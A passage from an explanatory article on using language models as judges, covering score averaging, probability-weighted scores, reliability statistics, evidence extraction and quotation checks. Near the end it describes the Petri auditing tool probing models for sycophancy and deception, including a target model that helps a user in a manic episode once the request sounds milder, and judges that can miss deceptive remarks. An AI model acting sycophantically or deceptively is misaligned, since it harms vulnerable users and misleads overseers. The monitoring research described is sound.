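| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria reduced performance more than removing the reference answer, and removing either affected the weaker model more. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation, slightly above describing all five. If a judge can infer the middle of a scale, describing every score may be wasted effort.

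The five runs agreed closely with one another whatever the prompt contained. GPT-4o's alpha across runs was 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.896 with neither aid, even though removing both aids cut its correlation with human judgments by more than a quarter. Yamauchi and colleagues measured only consistency on EvalBiasBench, which contains answers designed to exploit judges' biases. Removing both aids lowered GPT-4o's alpha on that benchmark from 0.865 to 0.811.

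When the prompt was complete, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before scoring barely changed the correlation, which was 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without it. With neither criteria nor a reference answer, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. On EvalBiasBench, reasoning also made scores much steadier when the reference answer was missing. Reasoning seems to make up for missing guidance, so it isn't needed when the prompt is clear.

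### Averaging several scores

A judge that gives one score has to pick 4 or 5 even when the two are almost equally likely, and the score doesn't show how close the choice was. The simplest way to keep that information is to ask several times and average the scores. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's single most likely score had a correlation of 0.635 with human scores, while the mean of five samples reached 0.666. The median and the most common score did less well (0.648 and 0.647), probably because they give a 4 where the mean gives 4.4.

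Averaging several ratings also helps newer models. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers from 1 to 10 with its reasoning switched off. The best answer got the highest score 71.7% of the time with one rating per answer, and 81.5% with the mean of eight. Most of the gain came from the first three ratings. Ties counted as errors, and averaging cut them from 20.4% to 4.5% of cases, so much of the improvement may come from breaking ties. Adding one sentence about what to look for raised single-rating accuracy by three percentage points at almost no cost.

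Eight ratings cost about five times as much as one, because the provider charged for the input only once. A judge that scores each criterion in a separate call can cost far more. Scoring the 4,100 transcripts of one Anthropic audit on 36 criteria takes about 148,000 calls this way, compared with 4,100 if the judge returns all its scores together. An evaluator with that budget could average many direct ratings instead, so the two methods should be compared at equal cost.

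### Probability-weighted scores

An older method gets a similar average from a single call. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used these probabilities to weight the possible scores:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Here s_i is a score on the scale and p(s_i) is the probability that the judge gives it. Suppose a judge is about to rate two responses from 1 to 5:

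| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.2 |
| Response B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3.7 |

The most likely score is 4 for both, but the weighted scores are half a point apart. G-Eval used weighting to capture such differences because its judges gave only whole numbers, even when asked for decimals, and often gave the same one. GPT-4 did not provide its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from 20 samples. On news summaries, weighting raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, and from 0.346 to 0.401 for the weaker GPT-3.5.

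*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) later compared the weighted score with the most likely score, using GPT-4o and three small open models. The weighted score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. It worked less well when the judge wrote an explanation before scoring, because the explanation concentrated most of the probability on one score.

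Probability weighting is now hard to use with the leading commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned token probabilities and Gemini models stopped with version 3.1 Pro, which leaves the GPT family. Even with GPT models, asking the judge for a number may now work better. Hsiao asked them to argue both sides, give a true-or-false verdict and state their confidence from 0 to 100. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the subjectivity of the quality being judged had less effect on how well stated confidence matched human ratings than on how well G-Eval's scores did.

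The method can also fail without warning on long scales. Before scoring any responses, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) checked how its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote numbers up to 100. The judge wrote them one digit at a time, so a program that read only the first token would have recorded a score of 85 as 8.

### Qualities that belong to the whole text

Some faults can't be shown by quoting a passage. Suppose the chatbot answers the café owner with fair remarks about the location, the menu and the décor, but never mentions that costs exceed income. The reply is misleading even though every sentence in it is true. A judge that collects quotations may find nothing to classify, while one that rates the whole reply could notice the omission.

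Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared two ways for a judge to decide whether an answer fully matched a reference text: checking each claim in the answer separately, or applying a single overall rubric. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, half of the answers left out half of the reference. The overall rubric was more accurate with all four judge models and used fewer tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 85% of the time with the overall rubric and 78% with the claim-by-claim check, while GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time with the rubric and 56.5% with the check. The comparison slightly favours the overall rubric because only its prompt mentioned completeness. Both designs returned a label, so the study tested whether to split up the text, not whether to ask for a number.

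A third design, which listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered each one, did better than either. It raised Opus 4.6 to 97.5% and GPT-4.1 to 93%, but used nearly 30% more tokens than the overall rubric. A split judge can catch an omission if the evaluator knows in advance what a good reply must contain, such as the fact that the café would lose money. Direct rating still has the advantage when nobody can list those requirements beforehand.

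Comparisons with human graders don't consistently favor either one overall score or separate scores for each criterion. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used the rank correlation Kendall's tau to measure how well GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people when grading student essays. On argumentative essays, GPT-4o reached 0.437 for one overall score and between 0.472 and 0.554 for separate scores on five criteria, once the rubric for these criteria included examples. Llama did slightly better on the overall score (0.576) than on any of the five criteria (at most 0.559). *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports the highest agreement on a dataset with one overall score, but good results for separate scores on another dataset. These results don't show whether a judge's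 own overall score is better than a weighted sum of its scores for the parts.

### Errors that cancel out

Supporters of a split judge can accept these results and still object that a small average bias does not mean that individual scores are accurate. If people give two responses a 4 and the judge gives them a 3 and a 5, its average bias is zero, but each score is off by one point. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the average bias was 0.11 points, but the average error on a single text was 0.49 points, and 0.61 for toxicity.

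Some of that error comes from whole-number scales rather than the judge, and a single human rater would also differ from the average of 15 people's ratings. Errors that cancel out don't affect comparisons of averages, but they do affect decisions about single responses and counts above a threshold, such as Bloom's.

Averaging makes a score more stable but no easier to diagnose. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, also notes this weakness of single scores. The judges had little chance to overlook anything in the rating tasks because each text was only a sentence or two long. In a 16-round conversation, a judge has to find the deceptive remark before rating it.

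## The case that repeatable scores can still be wrong

Averaging removes errors that cancel out, but not errors that a judge makes every time. Suppose a judge applies the leap-year anchors to the reply with the 29-day calendar page and always picks "holds" because it considers the sentence but ignores the page. The reply gets a 2 on every run, as does every other transcript in which the model says the right thing but does the wrong thing. The frozen rubric makes the scores perfectly consistent, and an evaluator who checks only consistency will conclude that the model resists pushback.

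Some critics argue that many published reliability figures for judges mostly reflect the responses being graded. If they are right, such a figure, whether high or low, is no reason to trust or reject a split judge or a direct rater.

### Stable verdicts that miss the point

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether seven judges notice when a scientific claim starts to go beyond its evidence. They made small edits to claims, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. For example, changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" should affect the verdict, while making the tone more formal should not. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They missed increases in a claim's certainty more often than increases in its scope.

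Choosing the most repeatable setup can also change the result. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. With the default instructions, the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Rerunning it moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100, but changed which model won or whether they tied on 21.2% of prompts.

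When the judge returned only a label, a rerun changed 5.6% of outcomes. But the overall score fell by 4.09 points, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Yorke had no correct verdicts to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show which setup was more accurate. The label-only prompt also left out other instructions, such as to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole change.

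### A perfect grader with a reliability of 0.52

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built a set of 210 short answers whose correct grades were known in advance. The answers cover 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements. Zhu assembled each answer from a random selection of its question's elements. When an element was left out, Zhu put a distractor in its place 65% of the time. A distractor is a sentence on the same subject that makes a different claim. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, then marked each element as present or absent. This resembles a split judge without the evidence step, since the model gives ten narrow verdicts and code adds them up. Haiku returned ten readable verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers.

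Zhu first calculated KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a standard measure of how well the items of a yes/no test hang together:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

K is the number of elements, p_j is the share of answers that contain element j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the elements occurred independently, the sum of p_j(1 − p_j) over all elements would equal s², and KR-20 would be zero. KR-20 rises when answers that contain one element tend to contain the others, which happens when some answers are much better than others.

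In Zhu's set, each element occurs in about 55% of the answers, so the element variances sum to about 2.47. The correct totals have a variance of 4.67. The correct verdicts alone therefore give 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52. Zhu's exact figures were 0.523 for the correct verdicts and 0.522 for Haiku's. The 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability, because a grader that never makes a mistake would get the same figure.

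In simulations, Zhu varied the judge's error rate and the spread of quality among the answers. All answers have the same chance of containing each element when the spread is zero, and that chance ranges from 10% to 90% when the spread is 0.8.

| Spread of quality | KR-20 with no errors | With 4.72% errors | With 10% errors | With 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
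| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

Haiku's error rate was 4.72%. A judge with that error rate can get a KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on the answers. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time on a varied set gets about the same KR-20 (0.457) as one that is wrong 10% of the time on a more uniform set (0.451).

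*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) shows a similar effect in real data. Pass rates from separate batches of eight responses correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 across all criteria. The correlation fell to about 0.71 when very easy and very hard criteria were excluded, leaving only those that between 10% and 90% of responses passed.

### Where the judge's errors go

Zhu's data can be laid out as a table with a row for each answer, a column for each element, and a 1 or 0 in every cell. KR-20 can attribute variation to the rows, because some answers are better, or to the columns, because some elements are more common, and it treats the rest as noise. One judge with one prompt filled in every cell, so the table contains no second judge or prompt for comparison.

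The judge's errors therefore look like real differences between answers or elements. An answer looks better than it is if the judge is too generous to it throughout, and an element looks common if the judge accepts it everywhere. Errors that consistently favor one answer can even raise KR-20. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at Haiku's rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. Haiku's real errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which brought KR-20 back up to 0.522. The close match with a perfect grader is thus partly a coincidence, which could not have been detected from KR-20 alone.

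Running the judge again won't reveal an error that it repeats. In a pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores on both runs, so its reliability would have been 1.000 even if the scores were wrong.

Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones shows that it marked 10.4% of absent elements as present but only 0.1% of present elements as absent, so its totals were 0.46 elements too high on average. In one answer about refrigerators, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the text never mentions. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so an evaluator would know which lines to rewrite first.

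These rates come from an artificial task in which the answers repeat the checklist sentences word for word, so Haiku mostly had to find a sentence. Zhu expects more errors with realistic rubrics. Counting the 30 unreadable outputs as errors would raise the rate from 4.72% to 18.3%. Zhu tested only Haiku on this set, and newer judges may make fewer or different mistakes, but the argument about KR-20 applies to any judge.

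### Two figures that look like accuracy

Evaluators often pass a response if it meets enough of the criteria. The dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy don't use the correct verdicts, so they don't measure the accuracy of that decision, although they are easy to mistake for it. The dependability index compares the squared distances of the responses' underlying and observed scores from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result for the whole pool.

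| Elements needed to pass | Haiku's actual accuracy | Dependability, Haiku | Dependability, perfect grader | Livingston–Lewis, Haiku | Livingston–Lewis, perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

A perfect grader has an accuracy of 1 at every pass mark, but neither statistic exceeds 0.85 for such a grader. Here, an evaluator who mistook 0.516 for accuracy would reject a judge that makes the right decision 90% of the time.

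### Varying the prompt

One way to learn something about the judge itself is to change its prompt and keep the responses the same. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do this with a method from school testing, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. In their version, the responses are the pupils and the judge's prompts are the questions. They used four prompts: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their model gives the probability that prompt p leads to a score of at least k for response j:

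$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here θ_j is the quality of the response, which is the same for all four prompts. β_pk is the quality at which the response has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α_p is how sharply that chance rises with quality. If a typo makes the judge stricter, β rises and θ stays the same.

Choi and colleagues derive two figures from this model. The first shows how much the spread of quality within each score varies from prompt to prompt, and they accept variation of up to 10%. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variance that reflects differences in quality:

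$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

The first term is the variance of the estimated qualities, and E[σ²] is the average uncertainty of the estimates. Choi and colleagues accept a reliability above 0.7 and read a low value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none met both standards on every criterion.

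Zhu agrees that varying the prompt gives information about the judge, but objects to the 0.7 threshold because reliability (ρ) also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. Suppose the average uncertainty is 0.2. If the variance in quality is 0.8, reliability is 0.8. If the same judge grades a more uniform batch with a variance of 0.2, reliability is 0.5, even though its estimates are just as precise.

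Some of Choi and colleagues' own results fit this objection. When seven judges marked whether chatbot replies were understandable, their reliability ranged from 0.34 to 0.53. At least one of them can probably recognise an understandable reply, so reliability may have been low because the replies differed too little or the yes/no scale recorded too little. The scale did matter for naturalness, where GPT-4o's reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

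On image-grading tasks, the judges' reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96), but their scores had almost no correlation with human scores.

An evaluator can vary the judge model as well as the prompt. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) does this with simulated scores from three models, four prompts and five runs. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93), but the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 once Kishore counted disagreements between prompts and models as error. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging four scores from two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

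Kishore had also built a preference for long responses into all the simulated judges. The reliability figures did not show it, because a bias that all judges share looks like a real difference between responses. Agreement with the simulated human raters also met the usual standards. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the judges' scores and the human scores grew with response length.

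### Do overall scores follow the criteria?

A judge can score consistently and still not follow its rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They fitted a formula to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores, and treated any variation in the verdicts that the formula did not predict as a departure from the rubric.

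| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts that the criteria do not explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Scores on most pairs of criteria were also correlated above 0.93, which suggests a halo effect. Computing the total in code would not remove that effect.

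These figures probably overstate the problem. Feuer and colleagues instructed the judges to decide how much each criterion should count for each task. A judge that did so might give more weight to correctness for a maths problem and to style for a poem, and one formula for all tasks would then fit badly. They also recorded "no preference" whenever they could not extract a score, which happened in 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's judgements, depending on the setup, but in only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's.

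The high correlations may come partly from differences in quality between the answers. Some were written by OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and others by GPT-4, and a much weaker model is likely to do worse on most criteria. All four judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reuses the measure with the same four, so neither study shows whether newer judges follow their criteria more closely.

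### Which question needs which measurement

Zhu sorts the questions an evaluator might ask by the data needed to answer them. Gold labels are verdicts the evaluator treats as correct, usually because experts agreed on them.

| Question | Measurement | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a pass or fail correct? | Accuracy against gold labels | Gold labels |
| Which criteria does the judge get wrong, and in which direction? | Rates of false acceptance and false rejection for each criterion | Gold labels |
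| Do the verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded? | Variance between wordings | Several wordings |
| Do the criteria rank the responses consistently? | KR-20 | Neither |
| Would a response still pass with a different sample of criteria? | Livingston–Lewis estimates | Neither |

Two or three wordings are too few to estimate reliability across wordings. In Zhu's simulations with three wordings, the reliability estimate averaged 0.865, but 90% of studies gave values between 0.667 and 0.988. Kishore recommends testing six to ten wordings.

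Judges that agree with one another can all make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five judges, three of them LLMs, graded 90 responses with the same rubric. Human labelers put ten responses in the top two of five complexity levels, but no judge used either level. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, therefore requires a separate comparison with experts.

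But gold labels can be wrong too. The same five LLM judges marked two answers as only partially accurate, although two of the three human raters had given them the top level. For each answer, the judges identified the same false claim, for instance that an SD card needs no power supply, and they were probably right. When several judges disagree with a human label for the same specific reason, someone should check the label.

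### Finding weak criteria without labels

Statistics that need no labels can still help an evaluator improve a rubric. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-397B answer five yes/no questions about a document's relevance to a search. The easiest was whether the document is on topic, and the hardest was whether it treats the topic in depth. They then used item response theory to test the questions instead of the judge.

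The estimated difficulties rose in the intended order, from −2.57 to 4.12. The depth criterion was the weakest at separating more relevant from less relevant documents, with a discrimination of 0.69 compared with 0.94 to 1.17 for the others. The average correlation between answers to two criteria fell from 0.60 to 0.12 once the researchers accounted for overall relevance, so the criteria were not simply duplicates. Similar checks on a sycophancy rubric could reveal a criterion that every response passes, or two that test for the same thing in different words.

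Schmidt and colleagues still used people to test the final scores, which combined the rubric with direct comparisons between documents. When human annotators found one document useful and another not, the method ranked the useful one higher 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmark's own labels.

Other methods look for criteria that don't belong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), LLMs acting as experts rate how well each criterion fits the purpose of the task, with irrelevant and generic criteria mixed in as decoys. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses agreement among judges to screen out criteria they can't apply consistently, but treats agreement as necessary rather than sufficient for experts to endorse a criterion.

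All of these statistics describe criteria that someone has already written, so none of them can show that a criterion is missing.

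## Does extracting evidence first improve the verdict?

A complete rubric is of little use if the judge overlooks the passage a criterion is about. Supporters of a split judge expect extraction to prevent this, because the judge must look for the relevant passages and copy them out before it decides. Critics reply that extraction adds a step that can fail, and that its errors carry over into later steps.

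### AutoSCORE

Wang and colleagues tested extraction on school pupils' written answers. In AutoSCORE, the model first fills in a structured record of what the rubric requires. For a science question, the record shows whether the pupil drew a valid conclusion and how many improvements the pupil suggested to the experiment's design and to the validity of its results. In a second call, the model receives this record, the question, the rubric and the original answer, and assigns the score. In the baseline, the same model scores the answer against the same rubric in a single call.

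The 6,656 responses tested were short answers in science, biology and English, and essays of about 350 words. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa with human scores, first for the baseline and then for AutoSCORE.

| Material | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
| Biology | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |
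| English | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |

Kappa rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all six on English answers and essays, where the rubrics have the most components. In one English answer, a pupil wrote that the author "organizes the article in parts" and gave two details. GPT-4o gave the answer a 0 when scoring it directly, but a 1, as the human rater had, after extracting the method of organisation and both details.

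GPT-4o's kappa rose with extraction, but the share of essays it gave the same score as the human rater fell from 28.0% to 26.9%. (These figures are from the paper's table, but its text describes a 26.9% increase.) The choice of model mattered more than extraction on the essays, since Llama 70B did better without extraction than GPT-4o did with it.

All three losses were on Llama models. The loss on science is ambiguous because Llama 70B's average error shrank from 0.66 to 0.59 points even though its kappa fell. Its loss on biology is clearer because its average error also grew, from 0.19 to 0.28 points. The biology rubric mostly counts key elements, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the task left little room for improvement or that extraction errors carried over into the scores. Extraction errors are the more likely cause, because a lack of room for improvement wouldn't make kappa fall,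 and Llama 8B's kappa started at only 0.087.

A flawed extraction constrains every later judgement, a risk that *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls "upstream lock-in". To see how often AutoSCORE's extractions were wrong, two trained annotators identified the components in a fifth of the science and biology answers and settled their disagreements.

| Component | Agreement with the annotators |
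|---|---|
| Science: valid conclusion | 89.9% (kappa 0.788) |
| Science: number of design improvements | 71.7% exact |
| Science: number of validity improvements | 89.5% exact |
| Biology: number of key elements | 85.9% exact |

If the errors in the three science components were independent, only about 58% of the records would be correct in all three. Some errors would not change the score. The rubric asks for only two improvements, so a pupil who gave three loses nothing if the model finds two. But a pupil with a valid conclusion and exactly two improvements would drop from 3 points to 2 if the model missed one. Wang and colleagues don't report separate figures for each model, so the check can't show whether Llama's extractions were worse than GPT-4o's.

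AutoSCORE tests only the extraction step of a split judge, because the model still chooses the score in the second call and can ignore the extracted record. It also used two calls where the baseline used one, and took longer with every model tested on the English answers. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation, which an evaluator could instead use to average two direct ratings. All three models in the AutoSCORE test date from 2024 and answer without a separate reasoning phase, so the gains may not carry over to current judges. Hong and colleagues ran RULERS without its evidence step, and the comparison of complete pipelines below covers that test.

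### Evidence before or after the verdict

An option that takes less compute is to ask for reasons and then a score in the same call. The reasons can influence the score only if the model writes them first.

Early results favoured extracting evidence first. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), judges that analysed a dialogue before rating it did better on 85% of the metrics. When the rating came first, it did not always match the reasons that followed. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) reports that GPT-4's average score for a set of dialogues was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although the reasons were similar. With a gap that large, scores from the two orders cannot be compared, but the gap does not show which order is more accurate.

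*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage. It compared three Qwen models with experts who had rated 700 chatbot sessions from 1 to 5. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Reason, then score | Score, then reason | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |

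For every model, agreement was lowest when the reason came before the score, though for Qwen3-Max it was only negligibly lower than with a score alone. Qwen3-Max did best when it wrote the reason after the score, so the written reason could not have informed the score. This undercuts Sun and colleagues' interpretation that the result suggests stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning. The judges also had to give their reason in one concise sentence and did not have to quote anything, so the experiment is better evidence about brief explanations than about extraction.

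*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that gave an explanation before the verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. On easy items, most judges, including many strong ones, did worse without the explanation. On hard items, weaker judges often became much less consistent without it, while a few of the best stayed stable or improved slightly.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) provides stronger support for extracting evidence first. Its judge first writes notes on each criterion, with exact quotations, but gives no verdict. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each criterion using only those notes and combines the scores into a verdict. The paper compares this judge with one that gives its verdict directly and one that has a list of criteria but no locked notes.

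In most of the tests, the judges compared two summaries in which one model had put the same content in different words. The researchers labelled one summary as an LLM's and the other as an older summarising program's, then told the judge that the labels were the wrong way round. The verdict should have stayed the same, because the summaries had not changed.

| Judge | Verdicts changed after the correction |
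|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 76–85% |
| List of criteria | 76–82% |
| Locked evidence | 5–22% |

Part of this stability could come from ties, since a judge that calls every pair a tie never changes its verdict. With no labels, the locked-evidence judges called 82–94% of pairs ties, which was correct for summaries with the same content. But the judges with a list of criteria also called 71–84% of pairs ties, and their verdicts still followed the labels. The published prompt has those judges give the verdict before the explanation, which may be why the criteria helped so little.

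Locked evidence also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The padding raised the share of verdicts favouring that summary by 9 to 14 percentage points for judges with a list of criteria, 4 to 11 points for direct judges, and at most 2 points for judges with locked evidence.

All five models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the study gives no confidence intervals. It measured whether judges resist irrelevant information but didn't test whether they agree with people about which summary is better. An evaluator with a sample of human grades can test that agreement by running both orders on the sample. If labels are the only concern, removing them from the prompt is simpler.

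### Checking quotations

The program that checks quotations searches the transcript for the same characters, ignoring differences in spacing or quotation mark style. If it finds no match, the judge has to supply another quotation or report that there is none. Each quotation should also include its message number so the program can confirm who wrote it. Otherwise, the judge could use the user's claim about leap years as evidence that the model had abandoned its answer.

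This check catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. Suppose the model replies, "Many people think 2100 will be a leap year, but it won't." The words "2100 will be a leap year" occur in the reply, so the program would accept them as evidence that the model gave in. Requiring whole sentences prevents this mistake, but the program still can't check whether a genuine sentence is relevant, or whether the judge picked it to fit a verdict it had already reached.

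*From Judgments to Issues* had an LLM list the legal sources that mattered to each issue in a court's decision. Most of the sources that annotators rejected appeared in the decision but had no bearing on the issue, and fewer were invented. The model also gave a reason for each source, and about 81% of these reasons matched how the court had used the source.

*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in a set of questions about Chinese essays. A model generated the questions, and the researchers filtered them. In a human check of 200 items, every quotation matched its source, but in 3% the quotations did not fully support the answer. Neither study measured quotations by an LLM judge, so the rates may differ for grading. *FindLink* (2026) uses a judge to grade answers to scientific questions, and includes in the judge's prompt the warning that "a valid identifier alone does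 not prove support".

Missing evidence is probably worse than irrelevant evidence. Wu and colleagues tested systems that collect passages for a model to use in answering questions. Answer correctness correlated at 0.96 with the share of the necessary evidence that a system found, and at −0.39 with the share of its passages that were relevant. In one system, increasing the number of passages from 5 to 15 halved the share that was relevant but raised correctness from 54.8 to 61.4 out of 100.

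Irrelevant passages did more harm with a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, on questions that required three or more documents. On those questions, two systems found about the same share of the evidence, but the one that returned less irrelevant text scored 68.1 for correctness and the other scored 56.7. Even when the main model, GLM-5.1, received exactly the right passages, it scored only 77.4, so perfect extraction would not guarantee a correct verdict. Question answering is only an analogy for judging, but it suggests that an extraction prompt should also ask for borderline passages.

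### When the evidence is that something is missing

To catch omissions, such as failing to tell the café owner about the losses, a split judge needs a list of what a good reply must contain. For each item, the judge either quotes the passage that covers it or records "not found", and the scoring rule treats "not found" as a failure.

A program can verify a quotation, but it can't verify a "not found", because the judge may have missed the passage. A second call can search for that one item, and if it returns a quotation that passes the check, the first finding was wrong. The judge also needs a "cannot assess" option, separate from "not found", for incomplete material such as a transcript that breaks off before the reply ends. *ScalableRAG* (2026) has a similar safeguard. Before one call grades a long response, another reduces it to its final answer, or returns "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" if it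 contains none.

Examiners can notice the same omission and still disagree about how many marks to deduct for it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai law exam that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it 1 mark because of the omission, another considered the section implicit and gave 7, and a third gave 8. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the missing section and gave 5.5, while Gemini gave 6 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5. Better extraction would not have resolved the disagreement between the examiners who gave 1 and 7, because both had noticed that the answer did not name the section.

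### Long agent transcripts

A judge is more likely to overlook evidence in a long audit than in a short exam answer. According to *Petri Concepts*, published by Meridian Labs, which took over development of the auditing tool Petri from Anthropic, Petri's judge reads the whole transcript with every message numbered. It then scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and cites message numbers in its justification.

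Evidence may be spread over several branches of a conversation, because Petri's auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. In one example, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. If the target model urges caution, the auditor can go back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. The judge sees all the branches, with the branching points marked, and in this example gives a 6 for sycophancy because the target helped once the request sounded milder. To show that contrast, the judge has to cite messages from both branches.

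A person can use message numbers to find the evidence, but a long message may contain only one relevant sentence. An earlier version of the judge, described in safety-research's *Scorer*, quoted the passages it highlighted. HackerNoon reports that this judge extracted highlights and citations first and based its analysis on them. Meridian Labs describes what the current judge returns, but not whether it picks the evidence or the score first.

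Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the judge justifies every score above 1 with references to specific messages. For most dimensions, a 1 means the judge found nothing wrong. If the judge overlooks a deceptive remark, the transcript gets a 1 for deception and no citation points reviewers to the remark. Reviewers who only follow the citations will find false alarms but not misses, so they also need to read some low-scoring transcripts in full.

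Other tools handle length differently. Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing agent transcripts, can require the judge to cite specific parts of the transcript, and its interface turns those citations into links. In the documentation's example, the judge lists issues and also gives an overall score from 1 to 10, so the model still chooses the number. LangWatch, which sells software for testing agents, gives its judge only an outline of the steps when a record exceeds about 8,192 tokens, and the judge chooses which steps to open. This saves space, but the judge can miss decisive evidence if it never opens a step because the name suggests nothing is wrong.

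### Judges that gather more evidence

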